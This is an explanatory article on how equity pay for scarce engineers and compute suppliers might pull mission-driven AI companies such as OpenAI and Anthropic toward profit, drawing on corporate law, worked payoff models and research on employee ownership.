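# How equity-paid employees and suppliers can pull a mission-driven AI company toward profit

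## Mission-driven AI companies, equity pay and who controls what

A mission-driven AI company is an AI developer whose founding documents put a public purpose, such as safe AI, beside or above profit. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have raised billions of dollars from investors who want a return, but both also give power to mission guardians (directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and whose job is to protect the mission). Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that let such guardians override its investors.

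The guardians also have to keep the company supplied with engineers and computing power, and the people who provide these often hold a stake in its profits. The value of that stake and the power it carries depend on basic company law and on how young technology companies pay employees and suppliers.

### Owning the profits and making the decisions

A share in an ordinary corporation gives its owner a vote and a claim on money, which comes as dividends or as a higher price when the owner sells. Shareholders vote mainly to elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, approves the budget and decides on big steps such as selling the company. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and loyally. Shareholders can sue if they think directors have breached these duties, but under the business judgment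 rule, a court will not overturn a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Threatening to vote the board out is therefore usually more effective than threatening to sue.

In most startups, the same people get the money and the votes. Venture capital firms buy stakes in many young companies and hope that the returns from one or two will cover the losses on the rest. They usually take preferred shares, which pay out before the common shares held by founders and employees, and they also ask for board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a typical case in which these firms often end up with most of the votes, so the company's funders can also replace its management.

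The law doesn't require this. A company can sell a claim on its profits that carries no vote, and a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and generally only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders but wider duties. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. PBC status lets directors favour the mission, but nobody outside the company can force them to. A 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, points out that the business judgment rule also protects directors' balancing decisions, and that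 only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, may sue over them.

### Why a young AI company pays in equity

Equity compensation is pay in shares, options or other claims on a company's future value instead of cash. Startups of every kind use it, mostly for practical reasons. People who provide something scarce can charge a high price for it, but startups have little cash, and banks are generally unwilling to lend to a business that may not last long enough to repay them. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, startups can instead offer a share of profits that might one day be enormous. Some also pay their lawyers in equity.

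AI companies face this pressure more than most because they need both the few people who know how to build the most capable models and scarce compute, the chips and data centre capacity used to train and run those models.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. OpenAI (2024) put its cash donations at $137 million and said it also received about $100 million in cloud computing credits and discounts, nearly all from Microsoft and Google. By 2019 it estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The cash donations covered less than 2 per cent of that amount. OpenAI's need for computing power was also growing fast. According to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney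 general, GPT-3 in 2020 took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 two years earlier.

OpenAI had a stake in this argument, since it wrote that letter to defend a plan to change its structure, but other sources support its basic claim. In a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said it would in some sense be preferable for OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit, and gave the cost of data centres as the obstacle. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) lists Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission, among the founders who decided that they needed a for-profit arm to attract talent and raise money. Musk and the other founders fell out over who would control it.

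A nonprofit has a further hiring problem because it has no shares to offer. A researcher who turned down Google for OpenAI in 2017 gave up stock and got none in return.

### Options, restricted stock and profit units

The oldest form of equity pay in startups is the option, a right to buy shares later at a price the company sets on the day of the grant. It pays off only if the shares rise above that price. With restricted stock, the company grants the shares themselves, or a promise of them called a restricted stock unit, and the employee comes to own them over time without having to buy them.

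Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own their equity. Grants commonly vest over four years, a quarter each year. Many companies add a one-year "cliff", so someone who leaves after eleven months gets none of the grant. OpenAI has dropped its cliff. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, interprets the change as a way to win scarce engineers from other AI companies.

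Suppose an engineer joins a company that investors value at $10 billion. It has a billion shares, so each is worth $10, and the engineer receives 100,000 restricted shares, worth $1 million, that vest evenly over four years. Two years later, investors value the company at $40 billion. If it has issued no new shares, the 50,000 vested shares are worth $2 million. The other 50,000 will also be worth $2 million if the engineer stays and the price holds. A real startup would probably have issued new shares in those two years, which would reduce the engineer's percentage of the company.

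Options on the same number of shares would have been worth less at every price, and nothing if the company had not grown. The table shows both grants after the full four years, assuming the engineer exercises the options that day.

| Value of the company | Price per share | 100,000 restricted shares | 100,000 options at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 | $500,000 | nothing |
| $10 billion | $10 | $1 million | nothing |
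| $40 billion | $40 | $4 million | $3 million |

Employees of a private company cannot easily turn their shares into cash, because the shares do not trade on a stock exchange. They usually sell through a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Fortune (2024) reported in December that the Japanese investor SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share from roughly 400 current and former employees, or up to about $4 million each on average. Only people who had received their grants more than two years before could sell. The sale valued OpenAI at $157 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, reported that a previous tender had begun alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft.

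In those years OpenAI paid employees in profit participation units (PPUs), which press reports often mistakenly call stock. Each unit entitles its holder to a share of the company's future profits. Raines explains the terms in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*. The units vested evenly over four years, and employees did not have to buy them. In job offers, OpenAI valued the units at the price investors had paid in the most recent tender, so each tender also set the value of the next recruit's pay.

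Ordinary shares in a company that loses money can still be worth something, because the company might be acquired or go public. An OpenAI PPU, by contrast, was worth nothing if the company never made a profit and the holder never found a buyer who thought it would. PPUs may tie employees to profit more closely than any other form of pay.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2019

OpenAI, which issued these units, started with the stated aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk, who gave $38 million in the early years, left the board in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company under the nonprofit, moved most of its staff into it and invited investment. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and promised employees "startup-like equity".

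The nonprofit's board, whose members choose their own successors, controlled OpenAI LP through a small company that the nonprofit owned. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions while limited partners put in money or work and share the returns. The small company was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) finds that the same company also controlled the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake. The nonprofit's directors, who owed their duties to the charitable purpose, therefore had the final say wherever an investor bought in.

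After investors and employees had been paid what they were owed, the remaining money went to OpenAI's nonprofit. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $1 million could become at most $100 million. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

This was a high cap. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calculates that 100 times Microsoft's eventual $13 billion would be $1.3 trillion, so OpenAI would have to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap cost Microsoft anything. That figure probably overstates the limit, since most of the $13 billion came after the first round. Even so, until holders reach a cap, they have the same reason to want more profit as any other shareholder.

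OpenAI warned investors and employees, in a large purple box at the top of their paperwork, that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, that the partnership might never make one, and that it could put all its cash back into research without owing them anything. It went further in the agreement for the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested, advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", on the grounds that nobody could tell what role money would play after AGI. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

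Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune (2019) that this bought a "significant but not majority" stake, and further investment raised it to 49 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft was also its cloud provider and built the supercomputers that OpenAI used to train its models. Microsoft never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, though it had a non-voting observer there for less than a year. The Fletcher School at Tufts University concludes that Microsoft lacked the power to help direct the venture it was funding, and OpenAI made much the same point to California's attorney general. This is right as far as votes go. Microsoft had no vote on the subsidiary's decisions, despite its claim on nearly half of the profits. OpenAI replaced this structure in 2025 with ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation.

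Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are financially disinterested, elects a majority of its board. The founders also hold a special class of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that these shares will let them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay.

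Both companies limited ordinary shareholders' power over the board while continuing to give claims on their profits to people they could not easily replace. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of its stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter asks whether the founders of these companies addressed the wrong problem by weakening shareholders. If shareholders cannot steer such a company toward profit, who else might?

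## The argument that employees and suppliers, more than shareholders, cause the drift

Amoral drift is a company's tendency to drop its social commitments over time in favour of profit. The economists Hart and Zingales named it in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), and in their account it starts with shareholders, who need not be greedy. Many would vote against doing harm but would still sell their shares to someone who plans to do it.

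### Why a shareholder who dislikes harm still sells

In the model, a founder sells a company to many small shareholders, and a new board then decides how to run it. The "clean" choice earns a profit of π_clean ($100 in Hart and Zingales's example) and harms nobody. The "dirty" choice earns a higher profit, π_dirty ($150), but does damage worth d ($60) to people outside the company. With these figures, society does better with the clean choice, since the dirty choice is worth only $90 after subtracting the damage.

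Each shareholder owns a fraction α of the company and puts a weight λ on the damage. Someone with a λ of 0 cares only about money, and someone with a λ of 1 minds a dollar of damage to strangers as much as a dollar of lost profit. A shareholder who feels responsible for the decision values the two choices as follows:

- clean: α × π_clean
- dirty: α × (π_dirty − λd)

The fraction α multiplies both lines, so it makes no difference to which one is larger. The shareholder votes for clean when

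λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / d

With these figures, λ has to exceed 50/60, or five-sixths.

With the figures in millions of dollars and the company divided into a million shares, each share is worth $100 if the company stays clean and $150 if it turns dirty. A shareholder with a λ of 0.9 who owns 1,000 shares values her stake at $100,000 if the company stays clean. If it turns dirty, she values her stake at $96,000, which is its $150,000 market value minus $54,000 for her part of the damage. She therefore votes for the company to stay clean.

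Then a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share and announces that, after buying a majority, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. Our shareholder makes more money by selling, whatever the others do. If the bid fails, she will have sold at $120 and can buy her shares back at $100. If it succeeds, she gets $120 instead of $110.

The shareholder's conscience hardly affects her decision to sell. A vote matters only if it decides the result, so when she votes she imagines that it will, and she feels responsible. Selling brings her money even when it decides nothing, and with thousands of other shareholders it almost certainly decides nothing. If there is one chance in a thousand that her shares decide the outcome, the $54,000 she would subtract for the damage shrinks to $54, while she gains $10,000 by selling into a bid that succeeds. The other shareholders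 reason the same way, and the bidder pays $120 million for a company that will be worth $150 million.

A board can anticipate a takeover like this. As long as investors expect the company to stay clean, its shares trade at $100, and anyone willing to run it dirty can profit from buying it. Directors who want to keep control can remove that profit by making the dirty choice themselves, so they may abandon the clean policy before any bidder appears, even if most shareholders would have voted to keep it.

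There is no equally strong pressure to turn dirty companies clean. Someone who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 million for it, and it would be worth only $100 million once clean. Hart and Zingales assume that people want to act well when a decision is theirs but get no lasting pleasure from having done so, so nothing would compensate the buyer for the $50 million loss.

The result changes if a shareholder follows Kant's rule and acts only as she would want everybody to act. She then counts the damage in full, even when her own shares don't affect the outcome. She would refuse to sell because the extra $20 a share is less than the $54 she subtracts for damage.

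The law has also weakened the mechanism since the era of hostile takeovers. Delaware's courts have made it very hard for a bidder to force out the last shareholders at much less than the original offer. Many companies also have a poison pill, which lets the board dilute a hostile bidder's stake, so in practice the bidder must first win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales accept that the drift may be less serious than it was. They think it survives where directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price. Shareholders are also unlikely to be the only cause, because some now press companies to act on environmental and social issues in ways that may lower market value, as Hart and Zingales later observed in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022).

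### From a bid for the shares to a bid for the people

No hostile bidder could have bought control of OpenAI in 2023, because its nonprofit board chose its own successors. Hart and Zingales had considered such a board as one way for a founder to keep a company clean. They thought it worked well in charitable foundations but rarely in businesses, where it also protects incompetent managers. In a footnote, they added that a founder who wanted a dirty company could give its managers strong profit-based incentives. OpenAI had both a board that chose its own successors and profit-based pay for its staff.

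Tallarita (2023) was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. The article came out in December 2023, two weeks after OpenAI rehired Sam Altman, the chief executive its board had fired. As Matteo Gatti explains in his review for the online law journal Jotwell, the central point is that Microsoft could offer jobs to Altman and his team even without a vote. Tallarita compares this to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

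An offer to hire away a company's employees can work like a takeover bid, but a poison pill can't block it. The mission, the profit cap and the nonprofit board bind the company, so if the people who know how to build its models leave, a new employer can have them do the same work without those limits.

Tallarita also argues that a company with airtight limits on profit would attract less capital than one that left investors some hope. Board Agenda quotes Tallarita as writing that a "waterproof solution" to the drift might exist, but that no corporate planner has found one yet. Tallarita argues that governments will therefore have to regulate the most dangerous risks.

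In this version of the argument, the staff are mainly something a richer company can acquire. They may also have their own reason to push for profit.

### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that employees and suppliers are the main cause of the drift. It calls them superstakeholders, meaning that they provide something the company cannot do without and hold a large stake in its future profits. This reverses the usual roles. In Hart and Zingales's example, a takeover bidder profits by breaking a company's unwritten promises to its workers, so employees are among the victims.

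The chapter's argument has five premises:

1. AI startups have to pay for scarce people and computing power partly in equity.
2. Equity changes what the recipients want. Salaried staff and suppliers waiting for payment prefer a stable company, because a failure costs them their jobs or leaves their bills unpaid. People with equity also share in a huge success, so they are readier to accept a risky strategy that might bring one.
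3. Workers usually have reasons to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit, since it can mean lower wages and layoffs. Skilled AI developers have little to fear from either.
4. Employees and suppliers can cripple the company by leaving. An ordinary shareholder mostly waits for it to grow.
5. The defences that OpenAI and Anthropic built against shareholders do little to restrain employees or suppliers.

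If all five hold, a company can disarm its shareholders and still drift toward profit.

The first premise is the best supported, because the companies' own accounts of their need for money and talent agree with it. The chapter's evidence for the second is how much employees stood to gain. A sale of staff equity in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300 per cent, but it is about 176 per cent.) Gains of this size give employees a reason to care about the share price, but they don't show that anyone changed their mind about safety because of it. The fourth premise has some direct support from Altman, who told an interviewer before the crisis that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

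The mechanism is plausible, but the weakest part of the argument is the claim that these pressures actually moved OpenAI toward profit. The chapter begins its explanation of the 2023 crisis with "one can imagine the following" and says that it "can only speculate" about whether the directors misjudged the power of staff and Microsoft. Later it adds the condition "if this process of amoral drift did occur". The introduction, however, states flatly that superstakeholders "drive these AI companies to maximize profit". OpenAI is the chapter's only case of drift, and a disputed one, since the chapter identifies none at Anthropic, whose ability to keep to its mission "remains to be seen".

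Weiss (2026) supports the mechanism in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, arguing that board seats and votes only partly determine who controls a startup. Anyone who controls money, computing power or knowledge that the company needs has informal power over its directors. Even directors who want exactly what is best for society may give in if the company would otherwise fail. The two works are not fully independent, since the chapter cites an earlier draft of Weiss's article.

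Weiss also blames investors and founders, as well as big technology companies. Fried and Reiter list similar groups when they describe the standard criticism of mission guardians, and equity-paid employees are only one of them. People who accept the theory of amoral drift can still support formal safeguards. In April 2025, for example, Hart signed an open letter asking regulators to stop OpenAI from weakening its nonprofit's control, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*.

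### A simple model of stake and leverage

The superstakeholder argument is that equity-paid employees and suppliers have both a motive to pull the company toward profit and the power to do so, and it helps to consider the two separately. The following model is only an illustration, with invented figures.

Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion. Its board wants to delay a new model by six months for safety tests, which would lower the company's value by $1 billion. Three parties each own 1 per cent of the shares outright: the employee who leads model training, the supplier that rents the company computing power, and an investor who has no other dealings with the company. The delay would cost each of them $10 million. Each also cares somewhat about safety and would pay $4 million to see the tests done.

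A stakeholder opposes the measure when

share of the company × value lost > what the measure is worth to the stakeholder

Here $10 million is more than $4 million, so all three are opposed.

To get their way, they also need leverage, the ability to change a company's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. The threat must be credible, which depends on the stakeholder's outside option, the best alternative it has if it leaves. The harm from its departure must also be greater than what the board gains from the measure. Suppose the board thinks the delay is worth $200 million more than it costs.

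| | Employee | Supplier | Passive investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on shares from the delay | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| What the delay is worth to them | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Future earnings if they stay | $30 million | $50 million | none |
| Future earnings elsewhere | $35 million | $80 million | none |
| Harm to the company if they leave | $300 million | $2 billion | none |
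| Resulting loss on their own shares | $3 million | $20 million | none |
| Can they stop the delay? | Yes | Yes | No |

The employee could earn $5 million more at a rival. Leaving would do $300 million of harm to the company, and the employee would bear 1 per cent of that, or $3 million, through the shares. The employee would still gain $2 million, so the threat to leave is credible. The board would lose more from the departure than it gains from the delay, so it backs down. The supplier could rent the same chips to another customer for $30 million more and would lose $20 million on its shares, so its threat is also credible, and the harm to the company would be much greater.

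An investor can sell their shares at any time, but the company received the investor's money years ago and has probably spent it. The sale changes only who owns the shares, so the board can ignore it.

A mission-minded board would care about losing an employee or supplier only as far as the loss hurt the mission, while an investor would count the lost profit. In practice the difference may be small, because a company with no engineers or computers can neither make a profit nor pursue a mission. This is why Weiss thinks even sincere directors may yield to pressure from employees and suppliers.

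The board may also refuse to give in. If it valued the delay at $3 billion more than its cost, it would go ahead with the delay, and both the employee and the supplier would leave. Fried and Reiter think critics have neglected this danger. They agree that guardians may resist commercial pressure too little, but argue that they may also resist it too much. They argue that OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company in 2023 and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

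The investor is powerless in the model because the company never needs the investor again. This is often untrue of real companies. Weiss explains that venture capital firms invest in stages, and their leverage grows as a startup runs through its cash. If an existing investor refuses to put in more, others take it as a bad sign. An investor could therefore demand an early product release in return for the next payment, even without a board seat.

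OpenAI's history counts against the chapter's claim that traditional shareholders are a "virtually nonexistent" threat. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years. The nonprofit still had formal control at the time. A company that has to keep raising billions depends on its next investors much as it depends on its cloud provider, so the superstakeholder argument is right only about shareholders whose money the company already has.

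Some investors can also put pressure on the board indirectly, through employees. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter mentions that Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz invested in OpenAI by buying shares from its employees. An investor who called off such a purchase would hurt the employees first, and they could then pressure the board.

### One employee among many

The employee in the model leads the training team, but most employees are easier to replace. Suppose that an ordinary engineer's resignation would cost the company $1 million. The board gains $200 million from the delay, so it can ignore one resignation or even fifty. It would have to give way only if more than 200 engineers left together.

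These engineers are in much the same position as Hart and Zingales's shareholders, but they have less reason to act together. A shareholder who refuses to sell into a successful bid gets $110 instead of $120, while an engineer who stays out of a successful protest loses nothing. Since the share price recovers for everyone, each engineer would rather let the others take the risk of protesting.

A mass threat to resign needs something to keep employees acting together. One solution is a pledge to resign that takes effect only if enough colleagues sign it. Another is an outside employer willing to hire everyone, as Microsoft was in November 2023. Equity may help too, because it gives colleagues who disagree about the dangers of AI a common interest in the share price.

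Once such a pledge exists, employees can find it easier to sign because many others are signing too. An engineer who would have voted for the safety tests may still sign a letter against them, because one more name will hardly change the outcome and she feels little responsibility for it. This extrapolates from Hart and Zingales's theory, which is about shareholders, but their reasoning carries over easily to employees. A letter signed by nearly the whole staff is therefore weak evidence of what each person would have chosen alone.

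A cloud company doesn't have this problem, since its managers can decide for the whole firm. In that respect, the argument about leverage fits suppliers better than employees. The argument about equity fits suppliers less well. Weiss points out that big technology companies often invest in AI startups for strategic reasons, such as early access to new technology or a market for their own products. These companies can also make money from their contracts with the startup. A supplier that owned no shares would still want to sell the startup more computing power.

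### What equity adds

Scarce workers have leverage whether or not they own shares. If the employee in the model had no equity, the threat to leave would be slightly more credible, because the employee would have no shares to lose value. But the tests would be worth $4 million to this person and cost them nothing, so they would have a financial reason to use that leverage to support the board's delay. The employee opposes the delay only with a stake of more than 0.4 per cent, above which the loss on the shares exceeds $4 million.

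Equity mainly affects what people use their leverage for, and it doesn't usually give them a formal way to use it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* notes that employee equity plans often give staff no formal way to influence company decisions. Most staff have far more influence through the threat to resign than through any vote.

Employees without shares can also push a company toward profit. They may fear for their jobs, or want to see a project released after working on it for years. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that in a competitive market, people who value their place at a company may put its survival first and press shareholders to accept the dirty choice. Equity strengthens this pressure, but removing equity would not eliminate it.

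Scarce employees sometimes pull a company toward its mission instead. Weiss cites press reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about how it was balancing safety against profit. In the model's terms, the mission was worth more to them than whatever they gave up by leaving.

A larger stake also strengthens its owner's threats only up to a point. The supplier in the model would earn $30 million more by taking its chips elsewhere. If it owned 1 per cent of the company, leaving would cost it $20 million on its shares, so the board would have to take its threat to leave seriously. If it owned 2 per cent, it would object to the delay even more strongly, but leaving would cost it $40 million, more than it would gain, so the board could safely ignore the threat.

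## What equity pay does to employees' interests

Equity gives employees a financial reason to favour profitable decisions. Whether they also favour dangerous ones depends on the kind of equity they hold, what else they own and when they can sell.

### One risky launch, three engineers

Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion, with a billion shares at $10 each. It has finished a new model and can launch it now or spend six months on safety tests first. If it waits, it will still be worth $10 billion. If it launches now, there is a 60 per cent chance that the model succeeds and the company's value rises to $20 billion. There is a 40 per cent chance of a serious accident, which would leave the company worth $1 billion, put its engineers out of work and do $10 billion of damage to outsiders.

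The launch would leave the company worth $12.4 billion on average, so its owners would gain. But it would also cause an average of $4 billion in damage to outsiders, which reduces its value to society to $8.4 billion, less than the $10 billion from waiting.

Three engineers each earn $300,000 a year. If laid off, each would need six months to find new work and would lose $150,000 in pay. The first has only a salary, the second also has 100,000 restricted shares, and the third has a salary and options to buy 100,000 shares at $10 each. The table shows the value of each engineer's equity, minus any pay lost in a layoff.

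| | Company waits | Launch succeeds (60%) | Launch fails (40%) | Average from launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | nothing | nothing | −$150,000 | −$60,000 |
| Salary and shares | $1 million | $2 million | −$50,000 | $1.18 million |
| Salary and options | nothing | $1 million | −$150,000 | $540,000 |

The salaried engineer wants the company to wait, because she would suffer from a failure and gain nothing from a success. The other two, who hold equity, do better on average if the company launches. Neither would have to pay for the damage a failure does to outsiders, because a share can't be worth less than zero and shareholders don't normally owe the company's debts.

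Options give their owner more reason to take risks than shares do. If the launch had only a 40 per cent chance of success, it would reduce the company's average value to $8.6 billion. The engineer with shares would then prefer to wait, but the one with options would still make $310,000 on average from launching. Her options are worthless if nothing changes, so she loses nothing if the share price falls.

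A salary may not make AI engineers very cautious either, since they have little to fear from layoffs. If the salaried engineer could find another job in a month, the launch would cost her only $10,000 on average.

### When owning shares makes people cautious

The average payoff is a poor guide for someone with nearly all her wealth in one company. Economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth benefits her about as much as halving it hurts her. On that assumption, if the engineer with shares has $200,000 in other savings, she would consider the launch no better than having $750,000 for certain. Waiting leaves her with $1.2 million, so she should support the safety tests on financial grounds alone.

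Now suppose she has already sold some shares and has $5 million in the bank. She can afford to lose the rest, and the same calculation narrowly favours launching. Selling shares therefore reduces how much an employee stands to gain from the company's success but makes her more willing to gamble with the shares she keeps. The engineer with options would want to launch even if she had only $200,000 in savings.

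An employee who owns shares only in their employer may be less able to absorb its failure than an investor with shares in fifty companies. This complicates the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's claim that OpenAI's employees had "appetites for risk similar to shareholders".

A cap on profits also changes the calculation. If the second engineer's shares could never pay more than $1.2 million, launching would be worth only $700,000 to her on average, and she would rather wait. But Weiss argues that capped owners are also less willing to give up value today for a possible gain later, including a gain from stricter safety standards. A long safety programme might have an even chance of making the company worth $20 billion, because customers trust it, or $5 billion, because rivals overtake it. An uncapped owner of 100,000 shares would expect $1.25 million from the programme and support it. With the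 cap, she would expect $850,000 and prefer the $1 million she already has. A cap discourages both gambles, so Weiss is right that it doesn't reliably favour safety. OpenAI's caps were probably too high to have much effect either way.

### Waiting for the next share sale

Employees who depend on tender offers to sell their shares also have to care about when the company's value rises, because the buyers can lower their price or withdraw. OpenAI's staff were waiting for such a sale when the board fired Altman in November 2023.

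When employees can sell shares only infrequently, a safety delay that lowers the share price only temporarily can still cause them a large personal loss. Suppose an engineer plans to sell all 50,000 of her vested shares at $40 in this autumn's tender. A safety delay would reduce the autumn price to $30, but the price would be back at $40 a year later. The delay would cost her $500,000 if she has to sell this autumn, perhaps to buy a house, and nothing if she can wait.

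More frequent sales reduce this pressure, and a stock market listing reduces it further, although companies usually restrict when staff may sell after the listing. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company announces its 2026 earnings. This gives those employees a strong interest in the share price just after that announcement.

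### The size of the stakes

OpenAI's valuation has risen more than tenfold since the staff share sale of February 2024.

| OpenAI staff share sale | Value of the company | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $27 billion to $29 billion | undisclosed |
| February 2024 | $80 billion | undisclosed |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | up to $1.6 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion |
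| 2026 | $852 billion | $7 billion |

The lower 2023 figure comes from Victor and Woo, and the October 2025 total from Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation* describes the latest sale.

OpenAI employees' shares have not risen as fast as the company's valuation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported a valuation that included the $122 billion investors had just put in. Without that money, the company's value was $730 billion. An employee who kept her shares after the October 2025 sale therefore gained at most about 46 per cent, while the valuation rose 70 per cent.

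OpenAI's staff sold only about two-thirds of the stock they were allowed to sell in October, when the company permitted sales of more than $10 billion (Fortune, 2025). Many employees probably expected the price to keep rising. Fortune also described the sale as a way to keep staff from leaving for rivals such as Meta, which was offering some researchers nine-figure pay packages. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

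*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Anthropic went public that November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Fore estimated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together held $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. At least 400 early employees had $100 million or more. *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026) notes that The New York Times put that number at 600.

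The average is misleading. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about $139 billion between them. If the $232 billion includes their shares, everyone else has about $17.5 million on average, and a typical recent recruit has much less. Even so, these are very large sums to hold in one employer's stock. If a safety measure lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, someone with $17.5 million in stock loses $175,000 and someone with $100 million loses $1 million.

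### What research on employee ownership has found

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* states that equity's ability to turn employees into "profit-focused capitalists" has been widely studied. But the two works it cites are about the pension system and how employee share plans affect shareholders' wealth. Neither directly tests whether receiving shares changes what employees want from their company.

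Economists have used randomised experiments to test a related question, whether owning financial assets changes people's political views. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen Jewish voters shares and other financial assets, with incentives to trade them for up to seven weeks. They found in *Valuing Peace* (2019) that this made the voters about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for left-wing parties, which were more supportive of the peace process. The holdings gave nobody a direct financial reason to vote that way. Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment in England and found that people who invested in stocks moved to the right on questions about merit, personal responsibility and equality.

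These experiments show that even small holdings can change how people think, and not only through self-interest. They don't show that the change always favours profit over other goals. The Israeli participants seem to have become more aware of the economic risks of conflict, and an AI engineer with shares might similarly think harder about an accident that could ruin her company.

Research on companies finds that options and voting shares can have opposite effects on risk-taking. *Non-executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation* (Chang, Fu, Low and Zhang, 2015) finds that companies that granted more options to ordinary employees innovated more, and attributes this mainly to the options encouraging risk-taking. The link was stronger where companies gave options to most of their staff and where employees owned fewer ordinary shares. This fits the example of the risky launch, in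 which options made an engineer bolder than shares did.

Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck's *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006) examined listed companies in which employees held a substantial block of votes. It found that these companies took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets, grew more slowly and were less productive than others. The paper concludes that employees voted to protect their wages and jobs as well as their shares, which is nearly the reverse of what the superstakeholder argument implies.

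How employee-owners vote now matters directly to Anthropic, whose stock market filing describes a plan to give staff other than the founders a special class of stock. Anthropic says this stock carries votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The employees who cast these votes will also own ordinary shares, and they have less reason than most workers to worry about losing their jobs.

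Stock options seem to delay resignations rather than prevent them. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that fewer employees left in the years after a large, broad grant of options, but that departures rose in the third year by enough to offset the entire earlier drop.

Employee ownership can also unite workers and managers against outsiders. Kim and Ouimet's *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (2014) found that plans holding less than 5 per cent of a company's shares could benefit both employees and shareholders, at least where the workforce was not too large. Larger plans brought smaller gains on average, and companies often adopted them to save cash or to ally workers with managers against a takeover. In a mission-driven AI company, a similar alliance could form against the people responsible for protecting the mission, although Kim and Ouimet's evidence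 concerns hostile bidders.

Employee ownership has a small average effect on company performance. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 102 samples covering nearly 57,000 companies, O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If equity usually greatly changed how employees behave, the effect would probably be larger.

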